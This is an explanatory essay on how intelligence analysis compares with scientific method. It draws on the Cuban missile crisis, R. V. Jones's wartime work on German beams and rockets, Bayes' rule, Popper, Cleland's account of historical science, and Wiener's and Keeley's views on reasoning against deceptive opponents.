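# Intelligence Analysis and Scientific Method as Ways of Establishing Hidden Facts

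## What scientists and intelligence analysts do with evidence

Intelligence analysts draw conclusions, usually for a government, from information that is incomplete and that other people may have hidden or falsified. Experimental scientists also draw conclusions about things they cannot see directly, such as the cause of a disease or the mass of a particle, but they developed their methods to study things that do not try to mislead them. Both groups weigh evidence, compare explanations and change their minds when they learn something new. Intelligence officers, scientists and philosophers disagree about how much further the similarity goes. The disagreement matters in practice when a government hears of a rival's secret weapon and has to decide how far to believe the informant, and what to conclude if nobody else has seen the weapon.

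### The controlled experiment

Suppose an agronomist wants to know whether a fertiliser raises the yield of wheat. If she spread it over a whole field and compared the harvest with last year's, the change in weather could also explain any difference. So she divides the field into forty plots and draws lots to pick twenty that will get the fertiliser, which is the intervention. The other twenty, the control group, get the same seed, water and weeding but no fertiliser. Drawing lots stops her from favouring the best soil and tends to even out differences between plots that she doesn't know about. If the treated plots yield more, by a margin too large to put down to luck, she has good evidence that the fertiliser raised the yield.

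One trial can mislead, so a scientist repeats it and publishes her method and measurements. Someone who doubts her competence or honesty can then run the trial again without taking her word for the result.

Much of science lacks some of this. Astronomers cannot intervene on a star, though other astronomers can point telescopes at it. Some researchers have deceived others by inventing data. The wheat grows the same way whatever the agronomist hopes to find, but patients in a drug trial may report feeling better because they expect to, so doctors give the control group a dummy pill and do not tell anyone who got which.

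### The intelligence cycle

An intelligence analyst can rarely run an experiment on a foreign government, and often cannot publish the evidence without exposing the person who supplied it. Intelligence services instead use a routine they call the intelligence cycle, a term Robert Glass and Philip Davidson introduced in their 1948 book *Intelligence Is for Commanders*. The CIA's *The intelligence cycle*, a short public briefing, lists five steps: planning and direction, collection, processing, analysis and production, and dissemination. Someone asks a question, collectors gather information, staff put the raw material into usable form, analysts work out what it means, and a report goes back to the person who asked, who may well have more questions.

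Intelligence work includes a step between gathering and interpretation, the evaluation of the source. The Independent's *Intelligence on Iraq's WMD* (2004) gives an edited text of Lord Butler's official review of British intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, which calls this step validation and puts it before any study of what a report contains. Unlike the agronomist studying her wheat, whoever validates a report must ask whether the informant had access to the facts, whether everyone along the chain quoted him properly, whether he wants money or wants to please, and whether he is making it up or working for the other side.

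The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 illustrates the whole cycle. The question that summer was whether the Soviet Union, already shipping large quantities of arms to Cuba, would also send strategic missiles, which could hit cities deep inside the United States. Collectors drew on refugees, agents, intercepted communications, shipping information and photographs from U-2 spy planes. Evaluating this evidence gave grounds for doubt. *A Theorem for Prediction*, Zlotnick's article for CIA analysts, reports that more than 200 agent and refugee reports had alleged missiles in Cuba up to 1962, and that aerial photography had confirmed none of them. The Soviet Union had also never shipped strategic missiles to any foreign country. Analysts put this together, and in mid-September they gave the government a National Intelligence Estimate, the formal joint judgment of the US agencies, which held that such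 missiles were unlikely.

Medium-range missiles were already arriving in Cuba. The first reached the port of Mariel on 15 September, according to the CIA history *The Cuban Missile*. Washington was restricting U-2 flights for diplomatic reasons at the time, and other sources could not fill the gap. The intelligence cycle then began again with a narrower question: what was at San Cristóbal, in western Cuba? On 14 October a U-2 brought back photographs of the missiles. Lehman (1962), in *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba*, an internal review from the following month, gives San Cristóbal as the flight's first priority.

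In practice, the work is less orderly than the diagram. According to a paper from the Royal Australian Navy, collection and analysis typically run in parallel in military operations, and the results go straight onto a shared display. The steps are best read as a list of jobs that somebody has to do, in any order.

### Three ways of being hidden

Some things are hard to observe because they are faint or rare. A side effect that occurs in one patient in 100,000 will probably not appear in a trial of 1,000, even if nobody wants to hide it. Researchers can find such things with bigger trials and better instruments.

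Other facts stay hidden because somebody who knows them never passes them on. In his lecture *Reflections on Secret Intelligence*, Omand (2005), Britain's former Security and Intelligence Coordinator, recalled a frantic search during the Falklands campaign for information about the runway at Port Stanley. Its size was crucial to judging what Argentine aircraft could do from it. British taxpayers had paid for the runway's recent improvements as a civil project, but the details had never reached the defence intelligence database. Witnesses also keep quiet out of fear or embarrassment, or because they do not realise that what they saw matters. In all these cases, the remedy is to find the right person and ask.

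Concealment means deliberately keeping evidence from an investigator. *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Heitchue, 2022) describes how Soviet planners hid the shipment to Cuba even from their own units. Concealment differs from other obstacles to finding evidence because the person doing it can respond to the search. A rare side effect does not become rarer when doctors look for it, but an army that learns when spy planes fly over can keep its missiles under cover until the planes have gone.

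Deception goes further and aims to make the investigator believe something false. It usually relies on false evidence, but true evidence sometimes works. Clark (2021) recounts that Soviet intelligence passed accurate details of the missile deployment through Cuban émigré organisations in the United States, knowing that American analysts did not consider those groups credible. Cuban émigrés had been reporting imaginary missiles for years, so the analysts dismissed the new reports, a few of which were correct.

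All of these can look alike to an analyst, who has either an empty file or one full of doubtful stories. Part of the analyst's work is to judge why.

### Secrets and mysteries

Analysts also distinguish secrets, which someone knows and is guarding, from mysteries, which no one yet knows. Omand credits the distinction to R. V. Jones, the physicist who built up British scientific intelligence in the Second World War. In September 1962 the presence of missiles at Mariel was a secret, because Soviet officers knew of it and a good enough source could have found it out. Whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would remove them under American pressure was a mystery, because he had not yet had to decide and no source could have known the answer.

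Sherman Kent, one of the founders of the CIA's estimating work, had drawn a similar distinction in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, using three statements about an airfield. The first is that a reconnaissance photograph shows a runway 10,000 feet long, which is as near to plain fact as intelligence gets. The second is that the airfield is "almost certainly" military. That question has a definite answer, and the evidence takes analysts perhaps 90 per cent of the way to it. The third is that the country that owns the airfield will probably lengthen the runway. This may be something "no man alive can know", since the owners may not have decided.

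A secret can be hard to uncover even when it has a definite answer. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, give the example of Osama bin Laden's hiding place. Its location was a matter of fact throughout the ten-year search, but it was still uncertain when President Obama authorised the raid.

The line between knowable things and mysteries is not always clear. Butler's review, in a passage that Geopolitic.ro (2024) reproduces, counts an enemy's intentions as knowable but "what a leader truly believes" as a mystery, though the leader presumably knows what he believes. An analyst may also be unable to tell which kind of question he is facing. Kent looked back at a 1951 estimate of whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia and could not say whether Moscow had been hiding a decision or had not yet made one.

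The distinction between secrets and mysteries also leaves out the ordinary scientific unknown. Before a fertiliser's first trial, there is no one to bribe or overhear because nobody knows whether it works, even though the answer is already settled and an experiment can find it. A secret also has a settled answer, but someone knows it and may reveal it or lie about it. Evidence can establish the answer in both cases, whereas a true mystery can only be forecast.

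### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

How far should one report move an opinion? The standard answer in probability theory is Bayes' rule, after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes. It is easiest to use with odds, which set the chances for a hypothesis against the chances against it, so that a probability of 10 per cent is odds of 1 to 9. The rule then reads:

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

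The prior odds are the odds before the new evidence came in. The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting that evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose an analyst gives a 10 per cent chance that a disused factory hides a weapons workshop. A neighbour then reports lorries arriving at night, and the analyst judges such a report four times likelier if the workshop exists than if it does not. Multiplying the original odds of 1 to 9 by 4 gives 4 to 9, a probability of 4 in 13, or about 31 per cent. The report has roughly tripled the probability, but the workshop still probably isn't there. Counting factories gives the same result. Suppose 100 of 1,000 such factories have workshops, and neighbours report lorries at 80 per cent of those and at 20 per cent of the other 900. That makes 80 reports from factories with workshops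 and 180 from factories without, and 80 out of 260 is about 31 per cent.

Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper that became public long after his death, set out the same rule for codebreakers. In his example, whose figures he called inaccurate, one man in five dies of heart failure. Two in three of those men die in bed, compared with one in four of the men who die of other causes. Learning that a man died in bed therefore multiplies the odds of heart failure by 8/3, raising them from 1:4 to 2:3, a probability of 40 per cent.

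Weak evidence can add up. Zlotnick describes two boxes of poker chips, one with 60 red chips to every 40 blue and the other with the colours reversed. A gambler draws chips from one box without knowing which it is, putting each chip back before drawing again. Each red chip multiplies the odds that it is the mostly red box by 3/2, and each blue chip divides them by 3/2. After 12 reds and 8 blues, the odds are a little over 5 to 1. After 56 reds and 44 blues, they are well over 100 to 1. Multiplying the odds this way is valid only because the draws are independent, and reports from people often are not.

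Evidence is diagnostic when its ratio is far from 1, meaning that it is much more probable under one explanation than under its rivals. Whether evidence is diagnostic therefore depends on which rivals are being considered. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Zlotnick imagines foreign troops moving up to a border and an analyst who thinks this twice as likely if war is coming as if it is not, a ratio of 2. But if the only serious alternative to invasion is a campaign of threats, the troop movement is nearly as likely either way, so the ratio is close to 1 and the evidence hardly changes the odds.

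In 1967 the CIA tried the method on the Cuban case, using the evidence from 1962. Zlotnick reports that the odds for strategic missiles started at 1 to 10 in January 1962, shortened to 1 to 3 by mid-September, and were even by the end of the first week of October. The result is only suggestive. The analysts chose their ratios five years after learning the outcome, and there were so few separate items of evidence that the starting odds, themselves a judgment, strongly influenced the final ones.

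The refugee reports were the hardest problem for the test. An analyst who already doubted that the missiles existed would also doubt the refugees, so the conclusion would influence how the evidence was judged. Zlotnick avoided this by leaving open whether any refugee was telling the truth and asking how much more likely unconfirmed stories of that kind would be if missiles were on their way than if they were not. Two hundred unconfirmed reports suggest that the stories would have come in either way, which puts the ratio of the two probabilities near 1. The Soviet officers who fed true details into the same stream of reports were, in effect, relying on that ratio staying near 1.

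### Where the views divide

Bayes' rule applies even when the people producing the evidence are dishonest. Turing's codebreakers used it on messages whose senders were trying to keep them unreadable. But the likelihood ratio depends on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, and a deceiver has some influence over those probabilities.

Possible deception may call for different rules of evidence, or for the same rules with more possibilities considered. On the second view, the analyst adds hypotheses such as "there are no missiles and someone is inventing them" and otherwise proceeds as before. Kent and Jones, who both thought intelligence work was close to science, lean toward this view. So does the National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011), a report by an American scientific advisory committee. It accepts that analysts often work with data manipulated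 to deceive them, and suggests that statistical checks for outliers and inconsistencies may help even then. The case for different rules starts from the mathematician Norbert Wiener's contrast between nature, which does not change its ways to defeat an investigator, and an opponent, who does. An opponent who knows which checks the analyst will run can prepare evidence that passes them.

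## The view that intelligence analysis is science with unreliable witnesses

The physicist R. V. Jones, who began working alone for British air intelligence in September 1939, still considered his work science. In *The Scientific Intelligencer*, he wrote that the way to find out what an enemy is going to do is "precisely that to which scientists are normally trained": observe, deduce, then if possible predict something and see whether it happens. He added that analysts also need the rules lawyers and historians use to weigh testimony, because wartime observers are often inexperienced or under stress, and opponents plant false information.

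The British search for German radio beams in 1940 illustrates the scientific part of intelligence analysis. A German document mentioned a radio system for bombing blind, and prisoners began to use its name, Knickebein. In June the British intercepted a message indicating that one German bomber force had the equipment. That force flew only Heinkel 111s, whose radio sets the British already knew, so the beams had to lie between 28 and 35 megacycles. In a 1947 lecture, *Scientific Intelligence*, Jones recalled that a search aircraft found the beams on the night of 21 June, on the expected frequencies and in the expected place.

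The legal and historical part of intelligence analysis deals with witnesses. In *The Natural Philosophy of Flying Saucers*, Jones concluded that witnesses are usually right that something happened at a place but can be wildly wrong about what it was. He based this rule on a case from 1941, when he received three reports within a few weeks about German building work on Mont Pinçon in Normandy. One informant described an underground aerodrome, another a long-range gun, and a third a radio mast 1,100 feet high, though the aerial was in fact about 40 feet high. Jones guessed from the site that it was a station for a navigational beam, and photographs proved him right.

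He also told of the American physicist Charles Kittel, who had to work out the pattern in which the Germans laid sea mines. Kittel's main evidence was minesweeper crews' estimates of the range and bearing of each explosion. He went out on a sweep and tested the crews much as he would have tested an unfamiliar instrument. He found that their estimates were worthless and that he could trust the crews only on whether a mine had gone off to port or starboard. Jones believed that Kittel solved the problem from the port-or-starboard reports alone. Kittel's British colleague refused to go, saying that a single trip might bias his judgement. He accepted the figures as accurate and was still puzzled when the war ended.

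Jones's favourite precedent dated from the late eighteenth century, when the French Academy of Science did not believe that stones fell from the sky. E. F. F. Chladni, a physicist who had trained as a lawyer, talked to people who had seen them fall and decided that they were telling the truth. The Academy agreed with him ten years later.

### The weight of the V-2

The best example in support of Jones's view is the V-2, the rocket that Germany began firing in September 1944. Aerial photographs of the German research station at Peenemünde had shown what seemed to be a rocket about 45 feet long and nearly 6 feet across. Britain's rocket experts estimated its weight from the only practical rockets they knew, which burned cordite, a solid propellant, inside a steel case. The whole case had to be thick enough to withstand the pressure of the exhaust gases, so even the best of these rockets were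 half steel and half propellant. One the size of the Peenemünde rocket would weigh about 80 tons. It would be pointless as a weapon unless it carried a warhead of about 10 tons, so the War Cabinet had to consider the possibility of missiles that large hitting London.

In June 1944 a trial rocket came down in Sweden. Air intelligence engineers who saw the fragments reported that two fuels had fed the jet chamber, and that the pump for one of them seemed to use the fuel itself as its lubricant. Members of Jones's section remembered the Claude process, an industrial method of liquefying gases, from elementary textbooks. A pump for liquid oxygen cannot use ordinary oil, because the oil freezes at the oxygen's temperature and can explode on contact with it. They concluded that one of the fuels was liquid oxygen.

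By then they had hundreds of reports about the rocket from agents and prisoners, many of them bogus. They picked out the five that named liquid oxygen as a fuel, and all five gave strikingly low weights for the rocket and its warhead. Jones told the War Cabinet that the rocket would weigh about 12 tons and its warhead about 1 ton, although the experts still insisted that nobody could build one so light. When the rockets arrived, he found that none of his section's figures was off by more than about 10 per cent.

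The test worked because someone who had worked on the rocket might well mention liquid oxygen, while someone inventing a story or passing on gossip was unlikely to, when even the British experts were thinking of cordite. Suppose, with invented figures, that 8 of 400 reports came from informants who really knew the rocket, and that 4 of those 8 mentioned liquid oxygen, while only 1 of the other 392 did so by luck. A mention is then 196 times as probable from an informed source as from an uninformed one. By Bayes' rule, it raises the odds that a report comes from an informed source from 1:49 to 4:1.

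Jones had learned about the fuel from wreckage, so he could check the informants' reports without relying on another informant's word. When pumps feed liquid fuel into a separate chamber, only the chamber has to withstand the full pressure, and the tanks that make up most of the rocket can be thin. The experts' calculation was sound, but it was for a different kind of rocket, and it therefore did not conflict with what the five informants had reported.

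In the invented example, the test rejects four honest, well-placed informants who happened not to mention the fuel. It would also have failed if a German officer had given a planted source the correct fuel but a false weight.

Nearly all of this is Jones's own account of a victory, with a little outside support. In *Some Lessons in Intelligence*, a 1993 talk at CIA headquarters, Jones quoted Walt Rostow's recollection of a ferociously emotional meeting in London about the warhead, from which a "reasonably solid" case for 1 ton emerged. Rostow was a young American air intelligence officer at the time of the meeting. Jones added that decrypted German signals from Poland had also led him to conclude that the warhead weighed no more than a ton, so the figure did not rest on the five informants alone.

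### Experts as spies on nature

Jones thought the experts had gone wrong because the government was using them for the wrong job. In Britain in 1939, people assumed that whoever built British radar sets would be the best judge of a German one. Jones borrowed an image from Francis Bacon and called such people spies on the laws of nature. Those laws are the same on both sides of a frontier, so a country's own specialists can report on what is possible. They are a source like any other, though usually a very good one. If their opinion conflicts with the rest of the evidence, the analyst should re-examine both and make the final judgment.

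Jones gave an example from 1942. Each German night-fighter control station had two large radar dishes, and three searchlights always stood around one of them. Jones reasoned that this dish followed the British bomber, because the Germans wanted to light it up, and that the other followed the German fighter. British radar experts disagreed. In British practice a second dish would be a spare, and they knew from experience how hard it was to guide an interception from two separate sets, which both had to be extremely accurate. They were right that using a single set was easier, but the Germans routinely built all their radar to that accuracy, and they did use two sets.

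Jones believed that physics encourages the error, because some of its greatest advances are statements about what cannot be done, such as sending a signal faster than light. A scientist whose experiment has failed is therefore tempted to think he has found another such law. British laboratories had spent eighteen years testing materials, including lead sulphide, to detect infra-red light beyond 2 microns, and had got no further than about 1.8 microns. In 1944 Jones's section proved that the Germans had lead sulphide cells that worked up to 3.5 microns.

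These mistakes could have serious consequences. In 1940 an authority on radio waves said that the Knickebein beams could not bend far enough round the earth to reach a bomber over England, and he nearly got the search flight cancelled. Britain's own experts at Porton kept responsibility for intelligence on chemical weapons, and they dismissed reports that the Germans had nerve gas.

Jones admitted that the experts alone were sometimes right, but he described no such cases, so his examples cannot show how often an analyst would be right to overrule a specialist. His rule also gives the final judgement to someone who knows less of the relevant science. He saw this problem and set a demanding standard for intelligence staff, who were to have a wide grasp of elementary science and be able to hold their own against the best experts in the country.

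### Occam's razor and the flying bomb

Jones called Occam's razor, the principle that one should explain observations with the fewest hypotheses, the surest guide to evidence. He also described how it misled him about the fuel used by the V-1, a small pilotless aircraft that the British called the flying bomb.

Aerial photographs and a stolen plan showed one fuel store on each launching site. A wall divided the store completely, and anyone going from one half to the other had to go outside and around a blast wall, so the Germans were evidently storing two materials that they had to keep apart. Jones's section knew that the Germans had already used hydrogen peroxide with a permanganate solution in another application, and that the two together could drive a rocket. When the section looked for confirmation, it found that men used to handling both chemicals had joined the flying-bomb regiment.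 It also found that the store, the only one for fuel on each site, could hold enough peroxide to send twenty bombs to London, which was the number usually kept on a site.

Analysts wrongly concluded that the flying bomb had a peroxide rocket motor. The peroxide and permanganate powered only the catapult that launched it. The bomb's engine was a new type that burned a low-grade hydrocarbon, and the bombs arrived at the site with their tanks already full.

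The section had observed, deduced, predicted and confirmed, but was still wrong, because most of the confirmations did not distinguish between the possible explanations. The divided store and the trained men were equally likely whether the chemicals worked a catapult or drove the bomb, and nobody had thought of the catapult. The capacity of the store was better evidence, but it fitted the section's theory only by coincidence. The error did not change what the British did about the launching sites. Jones thought that the razor can fail in the same way in pure research. He kept it as a guide rather than a strict rule, because it had disposed of many more scares than it had caused mistakes.

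### Kent's facts and Ben-Israel's refutations

These problems all involved physics, so a physicist might be expected to do well at them. Sherman Kent, a historian by training, wanted to bring scientific method to the rest of intelligence, and set out his programme in the 1949 book *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy*. Robinson, in *Tacit Knowledge and Intelligence Analysis*, describes it as research into the "probable objective situation" of other countries, by analysts who stay neutral, gather and evaluate data, and so approach the truth even if they never reach it. Kent thought that a critical mind that could find the most probable explanation of an old event from patchy records could also find the most probable course of future events. He pictured the work as a pyramid, which *Review of Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2023) describes as having a wide base of facts,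 sides of sound assumptions and the most likely future at the top.

Critics call this view positivism, by which they mean too much faith in accumulating neutral data. Ben-Haim (2018), in *Positivism and Its Limitations for Strategic Intelligence*, emphasizes uncertainty that nobody can express as probabilities, because there may be surprises that nobody has imagined. This objection is strong against forecasts, where the answer may not yet exist, but weaker against secrets such as the weight of the V-2, which was definite all along.

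The sides of the pyramid are a bigger worry, since a wrong assumption can support a very large number of facts. Isaac Ben-Israel, an Israeli intelligence officer, offered a remedy in a 1989 article on the logic of intelligence estimates. He had studied physics and mathematics before taking a doctorate in philosophy, according to Tel Aviv University's *Ben-Israel Isaac*, and his article drew on the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper held that no number of favourable observations can prove a general theory but a contrary one can refute it, so scientists should look for contrary observations. Ben-Israel argued that analysts should likewise work out what they would expect to see if an estimate were false, and look for that.

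Ben-Israel thought such an approach might have helped Israel in 1973. Israeli military intelligence had assumed for years that Egypt would not go to war until it acquired advanced strike aircraft or missiles from the Soviet bloc, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Analysts interpreted one report of war preparations after another to fit these assumptions. On the night of 4 October, the Israelis intercepted news that the families of Soviet advisers were leaving Syria. Eli Ze'ira, the director of military intelligence, later testified that this troubled him because he had no clear explanation for it. He did not change his estimate, and Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October. Under Ben-Israel's rule, somebody would have asked much earlier what Egypt would do if it had decided to fight with the weapons it had. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, had decided on a limited war of that kind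 in 1972.

Analysts cannot simply drop their assumptions, though. Ben-Israel discussed this in letters with the philosopher Paul Feyerabend. According to the summary on PhilArchive, their questions included whether an intelligence estimate is possible without a conceptual framework and what risks such a framework carries.

A more awkward problem for Popper's rule in intelligence is that the report that refutes an estimate may itself be false. An analyst who dropped a hypothesis at the first contrary report could be misled by any source who lied. Niemoczynski (2025), in *Applying Epistemology to Analysis*, similarly criticizes methods that discard an explanation over one or a few inconsistent items. He regards analysis as scientific, but thinks it usually proceeds by inference to the best explanation, in which an analyst looks for the hypothesis that makes most sense of all the evidence, including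 contradictions.

Scientists do not follow the strict rule either. Cleland (2002) points out in *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science* that experimenters rarely abandon a hypothesis when a prediction fails. They first suspect the equipment or the conditions, and vary them one at a time to see whether the failure was misleading. They do the same after a success, which could also be misleading. This leaves only part of Ben-Israel's proposal, the instruction to look for evidence against a hypothesis and then check that evidence as hard as any other.

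### Sciences that cannot experiment

Cleland writes mainly about sciences that reconstruct single past events, such as geology and palaeontology. Some experimental scientists look down on these fields. Henry Gee, an editor at the journal *Nature*, wrote that historical hypotheses are unscientific because no experiment can test them. Cleland replies that historical scientists test them differently. They think of several rival explanations for the traces they have found, then search for a further trace that one explanation accounts for much better than the others. She calls such a trace a smoking gun.

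Before 1980 scientists had many explanations for the extinction of the dinosaurs, including disease, climate change, volcanoes and an asteroid. Then Luis and Walter Alvarez found that the thin layer of rock from the time of the extinction contained about ten parts per billion of iridium, compared with a normal level of about 0.3. Only volcanoes or an asteroid could plausibly have put it there. In 1984 another team reported that the same layer contained extensive deposits of shocked quartz, a mineral that geologists find only in impact craters and at the sites of nuclear explosions. This convinced most geologists that an impact had occurred. Palaeontologists still wanted evidence that the impact had caused extinctions, and many accepted that it had only after Peter Ward's detailed study of fossil ammonites, a group of shelled sea animals, showed that the extinctions had been fast and worldwide.

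Jones had investigated the V-2 in much the same way. He could not experiment on the rocket, but he had two accounts of it, one describing a heavy rocket and the other a light one. A trace found in Sweden was consistent with only one of them.

Cleland, drawing on the philosopher David Lewis, also explains why such traces tend to exist. When a baseball breaks a window, glass flies everywhere, and a few pieces are enough to show what happened. Anyone who wanted to hide the breakage would have to remove every piece separately. Erasing most events takes a great many acts, even though a single act could have prevented them. Cleland adds that this asymmetry also makes events hard to fake, because other traces will usually reveal the fake.

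Jones met a case of this in 1943, when some British experts could not believe that a rocket could be as large as the one in the photographs. They argued that it was a hoax to distract attention from more important weapons. Jones reasoned that a successful hoax would draw British bombers to Peenemünde, and that the Germans would risk this only if the place were not a serious research station. He later found a German Air Ministry circular about how to apply for petrol coupons. The clerk who signed it had listed the experimental stations, apparently in order of importance, and had put Peenemünde above several that the British knew to be important. To fake this evidence, a hoaxer would have had to think of planting it in a circular about petrol coupons. The RAF bombed Peenemünde on the night of 17 August.

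This argument is about which traces exist, and an investigator still has to find them. Cleland accepts that traces may be too small or too scattered to read, and that they fade with time. Turner (2013) accepts her account as a description of one method but argues that it leaves out other ways a science can be historical, for instance in the kind of process it studies. Jones's view requires only the description of the method, because if geology is a science, an investigator can do science without a laboratory and can study something that happened once.

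### One case, a deadline and a secret

A critic can accept all this and still say that an intelligence service works under conditions no scientist would put up with. It judges one case at a time, by a deadline someone else has set, and does not publish.

Cleland has largely answered the point about single cases, and experimenters sometimes get only one chance as well. In 1976 the two American Viking landers tested the soil of Mars for microbes. They added radioactive nutrients to the soil, and it gave off radioactive carbon dioxide, as soil containing living things would. Heating the soil to 160°C stopped the reaction, which also suggested life. But a second helping of nutrients produced no new burst of gas, which nobody had expected. The scientists had fixed the experiments in advance and could not send new ones. Most of them later attributed the result to chemistry, and two of the original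 investigators continued to insist that they had found life, but nobody concluded that the experiments were not science.

The deadline is harder to explain away. Jones compared an intelligence service to a watchdog, which has to bark at the right time, because its master stops listening if it barks too early. In the spring of 1943 another British section raised the alarm about the 80-ton rocket before anybody knew enough to prepare for it. Jones had the same facts, told a few senior officers that he was looking into it, and went on collecting. A German misfire dropped the decisive fragments in Sweden in June 1944, about three months before the attack began in September. Without them he would have had to weigh the same hundreds of reports with no good way of sorting them. A deadline may force an analyst to answer while there is little evidence and prior assumptions count for most, even though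 it does not change how evidence bears on a hypothesis. A geologist with so little evidence can say that the question is still open.

In December 1943 Britain asked the United States for radar and shells to use against the flying bomb. The American chiefs of staff suspected that the Germans had invented the weapon to draw effort away from the Normandy landings, and they agreed to help only if someone they chose could see all of Jones's evidence. Jones was indignant. The Americans sent H. P. Robertson, a professor of applied mathematics at Princeton, who was convinced within an hour and later became Jones's deputy on the German missiles. Jones came to regard the inspection as one of the most useful things that happened to him. Any intelligence service can arrange such a check without publishing anything, and the check can catch bad reasoning. But Robertson collected no evidence of his own,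 so if the Germans had planted Jones's evidence, both men would have been relying on the same false material.

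## The view that a deceiving opponent changes the rules of evidence

Jones and Robertson had both come to intelligence from the exact sciences, a background that Norbert Wiener thought makes people easy to deceive. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) compared research to a game against the devil and asked which devil the scientist is playing. The Manichaeans, followers of an ancient religion that divided the world between good and evil powers, saw the devil as an opponent who means to win. He will use any trick, and he changes his methods as soon as anyone begins to work them out. For St Augustine, evil is only the absence of good. An Augustinian devil is a measure of human weakness. He may be very hard to understand, but he does not change once somebody has understood him.

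Wiener thought that physicists face the Augustinian devil. He quoted Einstein's remark that God is subtle but not "simply mean", and took it to mean that nature does not bluff. In poker, a heavy bet from someone who never bluffs proves that he has a good hand. If he instead bets heavily on 90 per cent of his good hands and 30 per cent of his bad ones, the same bet is only three times as likely with a good hand as with a bad one. If the other players work out these figures, he can change them.

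Wiener said that a physicist's results depend on his best moments, because he can fail for months without an opponent exploiting his mistakes, whereas a chess player's depend on his worst, because an alert opponent will punish a single mistake. A physicist who checked every reading for sabotage would spend most of his time guarding against tricks that nobody was going to play. Wiener concluded that scientists should be deliberately naive, but added that this useful habit tends to make them the dupes of unprincipled people in war and politics.

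Wiener gave no examples of such dupes, though conjurors have fooled some scientists in the laboratory. Jones is a counterexample, because when British experts suspected that the Peenemünde rocket was a hoax, he asked what a hoaxer would have wanted the British to do, which is how one plays against a Manichaean devil. Wiener's argument about effort is stronger than his claim about scientists' characters. It explains why the same degree of suspicion can be wasteful in a physics laboratory and necessary in an intelligence service.

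Wiener also saw that scientists sometimes face something like a deceptive opponent. He wrote that patients with hysteria often perform for an audience and may mean to fool it without knowing that they do. A germ that doctors seem to have beaten may mutate and become dangerous again. Although the germ has no plan, doctors still have to expect that a treatment will stop working because people have used it.

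### Falsifiability when someone is steering the inquiry

In *Of Conspiracy Theories*, the philosopher Brian Keeley (1999) used a similar contrast to question Popper's demand that a theory be open to refutation. He was answering the common complaint that nothing could refute conspiracy theories because believers dismiss all contrary evidence as planted. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories*, his article started the philosophical debate on the subject.

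Keeley replied that it is reasonable to expect misleading evidence when somebody is producing it. Physicists have trouble detecting neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything. *Of Conspiracy Theories* asks the reader to imagine neutrinos that also tried to avoid detection. Keeley thought that falsifiability was a good standard when the thing under study is neutral, but a poor one when powerful people are steering the investigation away from the truth. His examples were President Nixon in the Watergate affair and Oliver North, the White House aide at the centre of the Iran-Contra affair. Both men diverted investigators, who would have been wrong to drop their suspicions at the first contrary evidence.

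These cases show that early contrary evidence should not be decisive. Cleland found that experimenters do not treat it as decisive either, since they suspect the equipment first. But the cases do not show that a theory should be kept whatever the evidence. If the suspicion about Nixon was correct, there should have been records and witnesses to find, and investigators found them, including his own tape recordings. Had they obtained every tape and heard nothing incriminating, the suspicion would have been much weaker.

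Bayes' rule can express the difference. Suppose an official produces a document that appears to clear him. The investigator thinks that an innocent official would have such a document 60 per cent of the time, and that a guilty one would manage to forge it 30 per cent of the time. The document therefore halves the odds of guilt. If forgery were impossible, it would clear him completely. The possibility of deception weakens the evidence, but the document would be evidence of guilt only if the investigator had some reason to think that guilty officials produce such documents more often than innocent ones do. Keeley also allowed that even a lack of evidence can support a conspiracy theory, which is a separate and more doubtful claim.

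The usual objection is that this reasoning can be extended indefinitely. *The Warped Epistemology of Conspiracy Theories* (Blog of the APA, 2020) describes how a believer can always save the theory by adding conspirators or making them cleverer. If a witness disagrees, the believer can say he was bribed, and if a newspaper finds nothing, the believer can say it is part of the plot.

Keeley answered that a conspiracy theory becomes unreasonable because the believer has to distrust more and more people and institutions as time passes and nobody exposes the plot. Each addition makes the theory less probable. Suppose a theory now needs a newspaper, a court and a police laboratory all to be lying, and that even if there is a plot, each has only a 1 in 10 chance of having joined it, independently of the others. The theory then starts with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000. Keeley's extreme case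 was Holocaust denial, which requires so many people and institutions to be lying that a denier who reasoned consistently would have no grounds left for believing anything about the past.

That helps an investigator compare theories but doesn't establish when to abandon one. Keeley later doubted there was any simple test. Dentith and Keeley, in *The applied epistemology of conspiracy theories*, call the search for a single mark of a bad conspiracy theory "a mug's game". Boudry (2022), in *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories*, says the dominant view among philosophers is that each conspiracy theory should be judged on its own merits.

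### The price of information

An intelligence officer known only as "Major Murphy" argued for different rules on the grounds that science has no concept of the price of information. He was talking to Jacques Vallée, a French astronomer and computer engineer who studied UFO reports and printed the conversation in his 1979 book *Messengers of Deception*. Garcia Giner quotes the passage in *UFOs as a Counterintelligence or Information Theory Problem*. Murphy said that a scientist is happy with 95 per cent of the data, but an intelligence officer assumes that this is the cheap part and that he will have to pay much more for the rest. Hitler, Murphy said, had 95 per cent of the information about the Normandy landing, but it was "the wrong 95%".

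Nobody can check the officer's credentials, so the argument has to be judged on its merits. The claim about science is wrong, because scientists pay for information all the time, for instance when they run large trials to find rare side effects. Physicists even think that getting information requires physical resources in principle. In the nineteenth century, James Clerk Maxwell imagined a demon who watches the molecules in a gas and sorts the fast ones from the slow, which would yield useful energy without any work. Wiener explained that Maxwell's physics let the demon see without using energy, whereas modern physicists point out that he needs light. Light disturbs the molecules it strikes, and the demon can keep working only if fresh light keeps coming from outside.

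Scientists also know that missing data can change a result. Suppose a surveyor asks 100 households about their wealth. Ninety-five answer, and they have £50,000 each on average. The other five refuse, and have £5 million each. The true average is £297,500, almost six times what the surveyor would calculate from the answers, even though nobody lied to her. Statisticians call this selection bias, and they say that data are "missing not at random" when the chance that a figure is missing depends on the figure itself.

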